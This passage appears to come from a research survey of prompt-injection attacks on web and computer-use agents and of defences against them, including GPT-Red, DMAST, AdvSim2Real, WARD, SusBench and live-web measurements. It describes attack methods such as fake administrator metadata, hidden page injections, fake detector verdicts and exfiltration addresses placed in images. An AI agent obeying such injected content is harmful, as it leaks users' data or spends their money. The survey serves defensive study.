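In the web-text setting, the defender looks for information through a quick search or a longer "deep research" session, and GPT-Red can rewrite the text of one website before the defender reads it. This resembles SafeSearch, except that the attacker learns from the outcome. The defender doesn't face pop-ups or have to choose between two buttons.

In the screenshot setting, which is closer to the work of a computer-use agent, the defender chooses actions from an image of the screen, as OpenAI's Atlas browser agent does. GPT-Red has to submit a finished picture, made with OpenAI's image generator, Images 2.0. The system places the picture in a region chosen in advance, such as a banner advertisement or a block of user comments. If a draft fails, GPT-Red can change the layout or the words in the picture and try again.

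These pictures contain readable instructions, unlike the pixel patterns in WebInject and WebMirage. Related tasks put a generated image among search results or retrieved documents. In one example, GPT-Red produced a convincing receipt from the scenario's coffee shop that included an address for sending stolen data.

Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training with images than with text, and they plan to expand it. Their main comparisons also use text, so they provide much less evidence about agents that work from screenshots than about agents that read text returned by tools.

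### Why one defender isn't enough

In early experiments with a single defender, GPT-Red often settled on a narrow range of attacks, a problem called mode collapse. Once an attacker finds an attack that works, training does little to push it toward others until the defender adapts. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders, including some that were very resistant to particular types of attack. No single attack works well against all of them, so GPT-Red has to find each one's weaknesses.

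Researchers trained an attacker against nine models that did not change during training, then tried the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight. The attacks did not always work on the other models, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them. Updating the defenders during training also seems to matter, because attackers trained against defenders that stayed fixed did well against the model they had practised on but worse against others, and were more likely to repeat one kind of attack.

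The researchers judged how varied the final GPT-Red's attacks were mainly by reading them. Damianakis and Psounis counted how many known techniques AutoPI used successfully, but the researchers didn't do the same for GPT-Red, so it isn't clear how many kinds of attack it still misses.

### GPT-Red and human testers

The comparison with people uses scenarios from a 2025 public competition in which human testers wrote injections for agents that call tools. Wallace and colleagues removed the human-written attack from each scenario and had a model write a new one, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that, by OpenAI's figures, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%.

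Training accounts for only part of this difference. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human testers when it wrote a single attack without trial queries. It did much better once it could test its drafts. GPT-Red did better still, even with the same number of queries, and it tended to make more. Wallace and colleagues warn that people may find scenarios or types of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

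GPT-Red was then given a description of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office and practised attacking a simulation of it. Against the real machine, it achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordering another expensive item and offering it at the same price, and cancelling another customer's order. The attack used false metadata to make a message appear to come from an administrator. This is a single case, but it shows that an attack developed in a simulation can work on a live agent whose exact design the attacker doesn't know.

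In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks.

### How GPT-5.6 held up

OpenAI has used attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors to train each of its main models since GPT-5.2. To measure the effect, Wallace and colleagues had GPT-Red attack several models in the competition scenarios, which they had kept out of training. GPT-Red's success rate fell with each new model, to below 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6.

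The scenarios were new to GPT-5.6, but the attacker was the same one that had supplied its training attacks. A different attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red misses. A low rate per attempt can also hide a substantial risk. At 3.8%, the figure that The Decoder gives, an attacker with 20 independent attempts at equally difficult scenarios would succeed at least once with a probability of

$$1-(1-0.038)^{20}\approx 54\%.$$

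However, the test left out the safeguards that OpenAI's products add to the model, and GPT-Red had more access than most outsiders would.

GPT-5.6 did less well on attacks and situations that the researchers had withheld from training. They ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also withheld one dataset from each type of task, such as web search, and all tasks in which an agent works on software. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests.

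These figures are consistent with the success rate of below 4%, because the withheld sets include attacks selected for having worked before, while the other exercise counts every attempt, including poor ones. Some of the apparent failures also come from mislabelled or ambiguous cases. Still, the rate of below 4% clearly overstates GPT-5.6's reliability against the strongest attacks.

### DMAST

GPT-Red changes the text or images that a defender receives. *Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training* (DMAST; Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trains an agent to operate web pages whose code an attacker can change. At every step, the attacker can add HTML and style rules, for example to create a fake error message with a form. The false content appears in both the screenshot and the accessibility tree, but an attacker would need control of the site's code to add it.

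The 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 plays both the attacker and the agent, with different instructions for each. The agent receives invented private data, such as a password, along with its task. The attacker sees the task and the original page but not the private data, and wins if the agent reveals any of it.

| Outcome | Agent's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed, data safe | +1 | −1 |
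| Task failed, data safe | −1 | −1 |
| Data revealed | −1 | +1 |

Liu and colleagues call this a zero-sum game, although both sides lose when the agent protects the data but fails the task. The agent's penalty gives it a reason to keep working instead of refusing to act.

In the first of three training stages, the small model learns to imitate successful runs by a larger version of Gemma 3, as both attacker and defender. In the second, it trains on pages that contain attacks, paired with the action that would have been right on the clean page. Another model, which can see both versions of the page, writes the reasoning for that action without mentioning the attack. This teaches the agent to concentrate on its task, but an agent that learns never to mention an attack might also fail to warn its user.

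Self-play comes last. The system runs each task several times and compares the results using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. If $r^n$ is the reward from run $n$, $\bar r$ the average reward for the group, $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation and $\epsilon$ a small constant that prevents division by zero, every step in run $n$ gets the score

$$\hat A^n=\frac{r^n-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon}.$$

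Suppose the agent succeeds in two of eight runs. The average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.87, so each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the actions in the successful runs more likely and those in the failed runs less likely. If all eight runs end the same way, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Liu and colleagues therefore used only tasks in which both the agent and the attacker sometimes succeeded.

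They tested the trained agent on 100 tasks from VisualWebArena, which were more complex than those used in training.

| Agent | Revealed data | Completed the task safely |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 41.2% | 6.2% |
| Warning in the prompt | 8.2% | 3.1% |
| Trained against a fixed automated attacker | 30.9% | 8.2% |
| DMAST | 21.4% | 10.2% |
| DMAST and the warning | 7.2% | 8.2% |

DMAST roughly halved the leaks, mostly during self-play. Its advantage over training against a fixed attacker is less certain on these tasks, because each leak rate has a standard error of 4 to 5 percentage points. The advantage is clearer on the simple tasks held back from training, where leaks fell to 10.8% with DMAST and 14.6% with the fixed attacker, with standard errors of about 1 point. The task completion rate on VisualWebArena rose from 6.2% to 10.2%, a difference of about four tasks that could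 easily be due to chance.

A warning reduced leaks much more than DMAST did, but the agent completed half as many tasks as it had without the warning. Combining the warning with DMAST kept leaks low without this loss. The agent still failed more than nine tasks in ten, so these results are weak evidence of how a capable agent would respond to the same training.

After five rounds of self-play, the attacker succeeded about three times as often as it had at the start. Its injections also became more varied, progressing from generic account checks to notices that suited the agent's task. However, the attacker in the main test was the larger Gemma 3 model, which had also written attacks for the earlier training stages. It didn't adapt to the finished agent, so DMAST might do worse against an attacker that did.

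### AdvSim2Real

Training with GPT-Red or DMAST requires working tools or web pages to run the attacks on. Hashmi and colleagues simulate the pages with a language model, WebWorld-14B. The model takes the current page and the agent's action and generates the accessibility tree of the page that should follow, so it can simulate a new task or injection without anyone building a website for it.

In the first stage, another model writes tasks for the agent, a small model with 4 billion parameters. If $p$ is the share of runs in which the agent completes a task, according to a model judge, the task writer's reward before a penalty for repetition is

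$$q(p)=1-2\left|p-\tfrac12\right|.$$

The reward is 1 when the agent succeeds half the time and 0 when it always or never succeeds. This keeps the tasks difficult enough for the agent to keep learning as it improves. DMAST has no equivalent, because its tasks stay the same while the agent learns.

The second stage adds an attacker, which can place one notice on a page at a moment of its choice. To reward it, the system takes several runs without an attack and replays each one with the notice added. Leaving out another penalty for repetition, the reward is

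$$R_A=\frac{\sum_i c_i b_i v_i}{\sum_i c_i}.$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if the agent completed run $i$ without the attack, $b_i$ is 1 if it failed the replayed version, and $v_i$ is 1 if the notice appeared on the simulated page. If the agent completes three runs without the attack but fails two of them when they are replayed with the notice, the reward is two thirds. The attacker gets no credit for tasks the agent would have failed anyway. The agent then trains on the new attacks, attacks from earlier rounds, and tasks without an attack.

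Hashmi and colleagues tested the agent on 150 simulated form-filling tasks. The table shows how many tasks the judge marked as complete. Kimi K3 is a much larger model that was not part of the training.

| Agent | No attack | Attackers from training | Kimi K3 as attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.89% | 48.07% | 23.00% |
| After the first stage | 79.33% | 54.34% | not tested |
| After both stages | 81.33% | 57.48% | 30.72% |

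Much of the improvement under attack seems to come from the agent getting better at the tasks overall. The first stage contained no injections but accounted for about two thirds of the gain against the attackers used in training. Over the whole process, the gap between the agent's task completion rates without an attack and under attack by Kimi K3 narrowed only from 51.9 to 50.6 percentage points. The paper's headline improvement of 33.6% against Kimi K3 is relative, and equals 7.7 percentage points.

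Practice against injections still helps. When the researchers skipped the first stage, the agent completed nearly the same share of tasks against the attackers from training (57.04%), but a smaller share without an attack (76.67%).

They measured this resistance only in the simulator. The gain in ordinary ability carried over to a real browser, where the first stage raised the completion rate from 25.56% to 44.44% under a stricter check of the submitted form. But in 36.4% of that agent's runs, the judge accepted the result in the simulator while the same task failed in the browser. The simulator also left out some of Kimi K3's notices and could remove buttons that the task required. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well the final agent would resist attacks on real websites.

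### WARD's separate detector

WARD leaves the agent unchanged and trains a separate model to inspect each page. This detector receives the user's request, the page's text and the screenshot, and reports whether there is an injection and where. It has 0.8 or 2 billion parameters. It takes about 2.4 seconds per page, which was faster than the agents in the tests, so it could run alongside them without slowing them down.

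Cao and colleagues first trained the detector on about 177,000 examples from real websites and imitations of services such as email and social media. A model wrote both harmful and harmless text for the same kinds of places on a page, so the detector couldn't simply learn to flag every advertisement or message.

The next stage trained the detector on pages that contain a fake copy of its own output with a harmless verdict. Before this training, fake verdicts in both the code and the screenshot reduced the share of EIA pages that the larger detector caught from 100% to 25.81%. Afterwards it caught them all, although the fake verdicts in the test hadn't appeared in its training.

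In the last stage, Gemini 3 Flash writes attacks based on notes about what has worked on the same site and why earlier attempts failed. A validator, also Gemini 3 Flash, removes attacks that are implausible or not clearly malicious. The detector then trains on the attacks that got past it, earning a reward of 1 for the right verdict and location, 0.5 for the right verdict alone and 0 for the wrong verdict. The attacker improves by adding to its notes, so only the detector's weights change.

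This stage reduced the share of cases in which the attacker succeeded within ten tries from 28.75% to 5.62% for the smaller detector, and from 21.88% to 3.12% for the larger one. The websites were new, but the attacker used the same model and method as in training. Cao and colleagues also tried a different attack system, with GPT-5.1 as the writer. It succeeded in about 3% of cases against WARD and 92% against another detector, PromptArmor, but those cases involved tasks such as summarising documents, not operating websites.

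WARD wrongly flagged at most 0.35% of steps on ordinary web tasks, but it rarely stopped AdaptiveVPI's concealed pop-ups. The validator may have contributed, because it would probably reject an ordinary sign-in notice whose only harmful part is the link behind the button. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that WARD may also miss pixel patterns such as WebInject's.

### What developers report about their own models

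The results for GPT-Red and GPT-5.6 all come from OpenAI, which trained the attacker and the defender and chose the tests. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, so outsiders can't repeat the main comparisons. The figures for DMAST, AdvSim2Real and WARD also come from the researchers who developed them. But Cao and colleagues have released WARD's code and models. The concealed pop-ups that fooled WARD also came from a different study.

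Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports more favourable results from OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 97% on several tests of indirect injections in browsing and developer tools. These scores are much higher than the results on the withheld attacks, probably because the withheld attacks included the ones that GPT-Red had found most effective. OpenAI also found no increase in refusals of legitimate requests.

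OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed six times less often than its best model of four months earlier on the company's hardest test of direct injections. According to Help Net Security, the model failed in 0.05% of attempts when GPT-Red wrote the direct injections. Both figures are weak evidence about browsing agents, because an injection in a chat message tests whether the model gives priority to its developer's rules, not whether it can navigate a hostile page.

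Comparisons with other developers' models are loose. The Decoder likens GPT-5.6's remaining failures to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, but doesn't compare the two under the same conditions. In the Google results that Damianakis and Psounis cite, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. This figure isn't directly comparable to GPT-Red's success rate of below 4% against GPT-5.6, because Google counted scenarios, OpenAI counted attempts, and the attackers were different.

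*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* provides some independent evidence about the GPT-5.6 family, though from coding rather than web browsing. GPT-5.6 Luna was the only one of five recent models to follow any of the GitHub attacks. Luna may have been trained differently from the model in OpenAI's tests. Wallace and colleagues had also kept software work out of GPT-5.6's training against GPT-Red, which might explain why Luna was still vulnerable to these attacks.

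## How realistic the generated content is

GPT-Red's checks reject attacks that break a scenario's rules, but an attack that passes can still look odd to a person or need access that few outsiders have. Researchers may call an attack realistic because people wouldn't notice it, because an outsider could put it on the page, or because it works on the agents people now use. An attack can easily meet one of these standards and fail the others.

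### Would a person notice?

In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that people overlook model-written additions to a page. They used a browser extension to insert dark patterns into 55 real websites, including Amazon and Booking.com, as the pages loaded. A researcher chose a page and a type of pattern, and a script cut the page's source code down to its visible parts and styling. A language model used this code and a description of the pattern to write the program that inserts it. The researcher then tested the result and asked for changes until it looked and worked like part of the site. The model could write working code within minutes, but a convincing pattern took about half an hour.

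The benchmark has 123 inserted patterns of nine types, and 313 tasks in which a user encounters them. The researchers told 29 people they were in a simulated online shopping experiment and gave each 10 to 20 tasks. Afterwards, they asked whether anything had seemed unusual and why there had been so many pop-ups, protection plans and offers. Twenty-five participants believed that these came from the websites. The other four suspected that the researchers had added them, one because a similar design had appeared on several sites.

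The table shows how often people and five agents avoided each pattern. Three of the agents used the browser-use framework with models from 2025, and the other two were computer-use agents from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Dark pattern | People | Agents (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|
| Making one option more prominent | 100.0% | 95.2–100.0% |
| Required but unrelated action | 91.7% | 82.9–91.7% |
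| Fake social proof | 90.9% | 92.6–93.9% |
| Pop-up advertisement | 86.2% | 65.5–100.0% |
| Guilt-inducing wording | 85.3% | 82.9–97.1% |
| Disguised advertisement | 60.0% | 45.2–83.9% |
| Confusing wording | 46.7% | 34.1–52.3% |
| Preselected option | 44.1% | 13.3–36.7% |
| Hidden information | 17.6% | 8.3–14.7% |
| All patterns | 67.5% | 62.4–68.3% |

Confusing wording, preselected options and hidden information misled both people and agents more than half the time. The figure for hidden information is hard to interpret because users count as avoiding the pattern only if they click a particular line, for example one offering details of an extra fee. Someone who saw the line but didn't care about the fee would count as misled.

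People and agents did about equally well overall in SusBench, whereas agents did much worse than people in DECEPTICON. The results differ most for social proof, which usually worked on DECEPTICON's simple agents but which every agent in SusBench avoided more than 92% of the time. In SusBench's example, the social proof accompanies a free trial offer that the user can decline with one click. Declining the offer is probably easier than ignoring dubious reviews while choosing a product.

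The participants' failure to notice the patterns is good evidence that a model can imitate ordinary commercial clutter when a researcher corrects its work. It is weaker evidence about content that would look out of place in a shop, such as an instruction addressed to an AI. Several participants said they dismissed pop-ups by reflex, without reading them. The participants were mostly young, well-educated people who shopped online every week, so they had plenty of practice at dismissing them.

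Models have more trouble producing a convincing page from scratch. In *PHISHGEN*, Ji, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 14 models imitate the login pages of Amazon, PayPal, Facebook and Wells Fargo, and did not correct the code by hand. They showed 61 people a sample of the results beside the real pages and asked how similar each pair looked on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was only 2.02.

The generated pages had several common defects:

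- They reproduced the brand's name in 84.4% of cases, but a recognisable logo in only 18.2%.
- They imitated the style of buttons well but often left out the fonts and line spacing of forms.
- They resembled the original less when its design was complicated.
- Only 38.7% of the pages that displayed properly could also collect and store a visitor's login details. The most common fault was that the page accepted the details but never saved them.

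These ratings measure how closely a page resembles the original, which is a stricter test than whether it deceives people. Participants didn't have to decide whether a page was genuine, and a real victim wouldn't normally have the original open for comparison. Ji and colleagues also examined 64 phishing kits, ready-made packages that criminals had used against the same four brands. Of these kits, 42.2% had recognisable logos and 57.8% worked fully. Three of the models produced working pages more often, at rates of 70.9% to 89.7%.

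SusBench's additions probably looked better because the model had to add only one element to an existing page, and a person checked it. An attacker can also build on an existing page, as LoginTrap does by adding its pop-up to a copy of a real one.

### Could an outsider put it there?

The table compares what the main attacks assume. "Weights" means that the attacker needs the target model's weights to calculate the attack.

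| Attack | What the attacker controls | Knows the user's task? | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIA | Page code | Only which field the agent will need | No |
| AdvAgent | Page code | Has to predict the element the agent will use | No |
| Genesis | Page code | Yes | No |
| 2024 pop-ups | A pop-up placed on the agent's screen | Yes, in the main test | No |
| EVA | A pop-up on the page | Only while practising | No |
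| AdaptiveVPI, revised pages | A pop-up and the address behind its button | Yes | No |
| LoginTrap | A copy of a real site | No | No |
| AdInject | An advertisement slot | No | No |
| MUZZLE | A comment or post, and sometimes a site | Yes, from watching the agent | No |
| SIR | One forum comment | Yes | No |
| GPT-Red | A region that the researchers choose | Usually | No, but it often sees the target's word probabilities |
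| WebInject | The whole visible page | Yes | Yes |
| MIRAGE | A picture the size of an advertisement | Yes | Yes |
| Chameleon | One uploaded picture | No | Yes |
| WebMirage | One product or profile picture | Only the kind of request | Yes |

All of these attacks are possible for an outsider, but most require access or knowledge that a stranger with an ordinary account wouldn't have. To control a page's code, an attacker usually has to run their own site and attract agents to it. MUZZLE and SIR require little more than permission to post a comment, but they tailor the comment to a task known in advance. The 2024 pop-up study showed that knowing the task can matter a great deal.

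Chameleon, an image attack, requires the attacker to upload only one picture, without knowing the user's request. But it also requires access to the model's weights, so it can't be used against most commercial agents.

AdInject comes closest to an attack that a stranger could carry out, because the attacker doesn't need to know the user's task or have access to the model's weights. However, the advertising network's reviewers would still have to approve the advertisement. Anyone can also send an email, and VPI-Bench's malicious emails worked without knowledge of the user's request.

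The table also doesn't separate the access an attacker needs while developing an attack from the access needed to carry it out. EVA, MUZZLE and SIR all learn from an agent's responses, which an attacker could collect from their own copy of the agent.

### Does it work on current agents?

Saban tested whether techniques from earlier studies still work in the browser. Of the study's 793 episodes, 564 were short, single-step tests on two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, so there is less evidence on recent models than the total suggests. Attacks succeeded in 6.2% and 6.9% of those tests, almost always by showing a notice that the task was already complete, which made the agent stop.

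The 0% result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 comes from 140 runs on mock sites such as a staff portal and a shop. By the paper's breakdown, four of these runs contained no attack, but leaving them out raises the upper bound on the success rate only from 2.6% to 2.7%. Saban also excluded 18 runs of a banking task because the correct account balance had changed during the experiment. In two of those runs, the detector had recorded a successful attack that made the agent stop early. Including all 18 would raise the success rate to 1.3%.

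Forty of the runs used imitations of published attacks, including WASP and MUZZLE. The agent finished the user's task in 28 of those 40 runs. GPT-5.4 completed none of its ten email tasks because it ran out of steps, so its email runs are weaker evidence that it could work normally while ignoring an attack.

The study provides much less evidence about generated attacks. The one automated attacker, which added random strings to Saban's handwritten text, had only five tries per case and cost about $10 in total. It was designed to build on any string that beat the previous best, but every attempt scored zero, so it was in effect guessing. The attack system it came from also includes a small model trained by reinforcement learning, which Saban didn't run.

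Saban accepts that stronger attackers might succeed, and asks readers not to cite the benchmark as evidence that agents are safe in everyday use.

Other results on recent models are less reassuring. Saban ran 50 cases from VPI-Bench on the same two models. An agent began to follow the attack in one of the 30 pop-up cases, but in five of the 20 cases with the injection in a chat message or email. Most of these attempts ended at a login page, so they did no damage. SIR's comments also worked in some cases against Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8, though its tasks gave the agent more reason to trust a comment than Saban's tasks did.

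Newer models seem to be much better at resisting injection in the browser. Saban cites Anthropic's own tests, in which repeated injection attempts succeeded in 49.36% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.29% against Sonnet 4.6. A published success rate can therefore be out of date within one model generation.

Saban also audited six earlier studies to see whether anyone could still reproduce their main results. According to the paper, four of them relied on a target model that its developer had retired and on attack text that the researchers had never released. This seems too harsh on at least RedTeamCUA. The audit lists that study's attack text as unreleased, but Xiong and colleagues used its handwritten comment to test newer models.

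The criticism is more convincing for trained attackers. RL-Hammer, one of the audited systems, used reinforcement learning to reach a 98% success rate against GPT-4o. Saban explains that training let the attacker drift from natural language, so its text can be strange in ways nobody would reproduce from a description. Saban suspects the attacks work because of this strangeness, since developers mostly train models to reject attacks that read like ordinary writing. If so, the text that works best on an agent may be the text a person would find most suspicious. AdaptiveVPI is evidence against this, because its plainest notices misled agents most of the time, but it tested only small models.

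### Injections on the live web

Three measurements published in March and April 2026 show what prompt injections people have put on real websites. The largest, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, nearly all from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions, then checked the matches to remove tutorials and news articles. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. In Common Crawl, about one page in 124,000 contained an injection.

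Most of these injections were simple and repetitive. 95% of them came from 54 templates, and 99% were direct instructions to the model to do something else. More than half (8,469) were meant to make it produce useless output, such as random numbers. Many others were defensive, with 4,093 meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material and 3,096 meant to expose automated visitors. Another 1,521 promoted a product, a website or a person. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or a system's hidden instructions.

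Site operators placed about 80% of the injections themselves, and only 1.4% came from user interactions such as comments. Comments that attack other people's agents, as in MUZZLE and SIR, are therefore rare in this data. However, Common Crawl leaves out most social media, where such comments would be easiest to post.

The researchers also took 100 of the injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, using four versions of each page. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The models could only write summaries, so the test doesn't show whether an agent would have clicked or paid for anything.

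Google ran a similar search of Common Crawl and had its Gemini model and human reviewers check the matches. It found pranks, attempts to influence search results and a small number of malicious injections, which mostly looked like experiments by individual site owners. It didn't find significant use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025. One long promotional injection seemed to come from an automated search-optimisation tool, the clearest sign in these measurements that someone is already generating injections by machine. Google reports that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gives no totals, so the increase could be a small number of pages.

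*Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes more serious aims. Some pages tried to make an agent donate money, buy running shoes or send $5,000 to the attacker's account. Another page advertised military glasses with a fake discount and contained a hidden instruction telling AI systems that review advertisements to approve the ad. AdInject did not test whether its ads could pass such a review. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an instruction has worked on a real review system.

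The injections found on the live web are much cruder than those in laboratory studies. A typical one gives every visitor the same command, while MUZZLE and GPT-Red fit their text to a particular task and revise it after each failure. The difference could partly reflect how the researchers searched. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* and Google both began by looking for familiar injection phrases, so they would miss an ordinary-looking sign-in notice with a harmful link. Their results are good evidence that crude injections exist in large numbers, but not that sophisticated ones are rare.

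Live pages may still pose a significant risk even though their injections are crudely worded. In the BrowseSafe++ study, injections from live websites worked far more often after a model rewrote them using the agent's responses. Anyone who can write to a page could do the same at little cost.

### When nobody is watching

About 87% of the injections in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* were invisible to people. Most were in places that browsers don't display, such as comments in the page's code or the HTTP headers sent with it. Others were in text that was too small or faint to read, or that was covered by other content. Site owners presumably hide injections to avoid confusing human visitors.

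A user who asks an agent to book a hotel and returns only for the confirmation never sees the pages the agent visited. An obvious pop-up is as hidden from that user as an invisible instruction, which is why the 2024 pop-up study did not try to hide its attack. The user is more likely to notice the result, such as a missing booking or an unexpected charge, and SIR's joint success criterion partly reflects this.

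Hiding an injection is still useful when other people can remove it. A forum's moderators might delete a strange comment, and an advertising network might reject a strange picture. An attacker who owns the website faces less risk of removal, though visitors could still report the site.

Hiding text can make an attack less effective. In the summarising test, models followed 3.9% of injections when they received a page as plain text and 1.1% when they received its HTML. The researchers suggest that models could tell from the HTML that the text was hidden. Part of the gap arose because many pages were too long in HTML, and models failed to produce a usable answer in 20.3% of HTML runs. Models also followed 1.1% of injections when they received a structured snapshot of the displayed page. Few of those runs failed in this way, but the snapshot may have left out some of the hidden text.

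Asking users to watch their agents would offer limited protection. Guo and colleagues' participants were doing the shopping themselves, and most still thought the inserted patterns were part of the site. People supervising an agent would probably pay less attention. Even a careful observer would see nothing wrong with an AdaptiveVPI notice, because the harmful address behind its button doesn't appear on the screen.

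## Which of the agent's inputs is most easily misled

Hidden text, visible text and altered images reach an agent through different inputs. It is hard to tell which input is easiest to exploit, because most studies compare agents that also differ in their models, software and defences. A fair test would keep the agent, the task and the injection the same and change only what the agent receives, and a few experiments come close to this.

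### Adding the accessibility tree to a screenshot

In RedTeamCUA, Liao and colleagues gave agents either a screenshot alone or a screenshot with the accessibility tree. The injections were ordinary text in forum posts, chat messages and shared documents, so they appeared in both. An attack again counted as successful if it worked in at least one of three runs, and a model judge recorded whether the agent attempted the attacker's goal. Operator normally asks the user to approve risky actions. The version without checks simulates a user who approves everything.

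| Agent | Success, screenshot | Success, with tree | Attempts, screenshot | Attempts, with tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 48.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39.3% | 33.5% | 59.0% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4o | 66.2% | 54.2% | 92.5% | 79.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 31.2% | 16.4% | 74.4% | 58.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 42.9% | 38.7% | 64.4% | 53.8% |
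| Operator without checks | 30.9% | 20.7% | 47.8% | 33.8% |
| Operator | 7.6% | 8.5% | 14.1% | 11.7% |

With the tree, attempts fell for all seven agents, and the attack success rate fell for all except Operator with its checks on, which was already hard to attack. Liao and colleagues suggest that models recognise an injection more easily when they receive it as text than when they read it from a picture.

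Their own test of detectors gives this explanation only mixed support. They ran PromptArmor, a detector that asks a language model whether a page contains an injection, on 50 of the most successful injections. With GPT-4o, it found 30% of the injections in screenshots but only 8% in the tree. With GPT-4.1, it found 2% in screenshots and 28% in the tree, and with o4-mini it found 10% in each. As an agent, GPT-4o was harder to mislead when it had the tree, but as a detector it was worse at finding injections there than in screenshots.

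Some agents also completed fewer of the users' tasks with the tree. In runs with an injection, the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 96.16% from screenshots and 84.43% with the tree, and Operator's rate fell from 76.80% to 60.56%. Each run was limited to ten steps, so an agent that worked more slowly with the extra text had less time to carry out an attack.

The two conditions also seem to cover different sets of cases. The unrounded percentages with the tree all correspond to whole numbers out of 212 to 216 cases, and those with screenshots to whole numbers out of 832 to 834. RedTeamCUA has 216 scenarios, each in four versions, so the agents with the tree apparently faced only about a quarter of the benchmark.

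This could matter a lot, because half of the versions give the agent a detailed request and half a vague one. With screenshots alone, detailed requests lowered the attack success rate from 41.37% to 21.10% for Operator without checks, and from 47.48% to 38.54% for the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the tree condition used only detailed requests, that would explain nearly all of the drop for these two agents. It wouldn't explain the drop for GPT-4o, whose rate with detailed requests was still 65.50%. The tree probably helped some agents, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

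The choice of model matters more than the tree does. Liao and colleagues also ran full-length tests of 50 of the most dangerous cases on newer Claude models using screenshots. Attacks succeeded in 60% of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 83% against Opus 4.5 and 50% against Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 identified the injection as an attack every time it resisted, while Opus 4.5 did so only three times.

### Adding a screenshot to the accessibility tree

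*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) made the opposite comparison. TRAP uses copies of six popular sites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn, and puts the injection in text that a user could edit. An attack succeeds if the agent clicks the injected button or link. The agents normally receive only the accessibility tree. Across 630 combinations of task and injection, the attack success rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

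Korgul and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on the calendar site with and without screenshots. The attack succeeded in 9 of 104 runs (8.7%) with the tree alone and 11 of 105 (10.5%) with the tree and screenshots, a difference that was not statistically significant. The test is too small to show that screenshots have no effect, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 6 percentage points to a rise of about 10, so screenshots could still have doubled the rate. The agent also completed the user's task in only about one run in ten, so it may often have failed for reasons unrelated to the injection.

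This result doesn't contradict RedTeamCUA's, because the two studies started from different baselines. If $r_S$ is the attack success rate with a screenshot alone, $r_T$ the rate with the tree alone and $r_{ST}$ the rate with both, then RedTeamCUA measured

$$r_{ST}-r_S,$$

while TRAP measured

$$r_{ST}-r_T.$$

The first difference can be negative while the second is close to zero. This would happen if the tree gave an agent most of its protection and adding a screenshot changed little. An agent with only the tree would then be safer than one with only a screenshot. But the two studies used different agents, sites and definitions of success, so their results can't be combined to prove this. A single study would need to test all three conditions.

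Korgul and colleagues found much larger differences when they changed the injection and left the agent's inputs alone. They put the same 35 texts in an email, once with a button and once with an ordinary link. Claude 3.7 Sonnet clicked the button in 46% of cases and the link in 6%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked the button in 66% and the link in 9%. In another test, they changed at most a fifth of an injection's words to mention the user's task. On the calendar site, this raised the average success rate across six models from 3.3% to 18.6%. Both tests cover only one or two tasks, but they suggest that the kind of element and the wording can matter more than whether the agent also has a screenshot.

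### VPI-Bench's two groups of agents

VPI-Bench, a benchmark by Cao and colleagues, seems at first to show that browser-use agents are much easier to mislead than computer-use agents. Of its 306 cases, 219 test computer-use agents and 87 test browser-use agents. The highest attack success rate on any platform was 51% against computer-use agents and 100% against browser-use agents.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the only model in both groups, so it allows the closest comparison.

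| Platform | Form of the injection | Computer-use | Browser-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Pop-up | 31.7% | 100.0% |
| Booking | Pop-up | 36.7% | 98.3% |
| BBC | Pop-up | 16.7% | 96.5% |
| Messenger | Chat message | 46.2% | 16.7% |
| Email | Email | 37.2% | 36.7% |

The browser-use version did far worse against pop-ups, about the same on email and better on Messenger. This inconsistency suggests that receiving the page's elements does not make an agent easier to mislead in general, although the Messenger result is based on only 13 cases for one version and 10 for the other.

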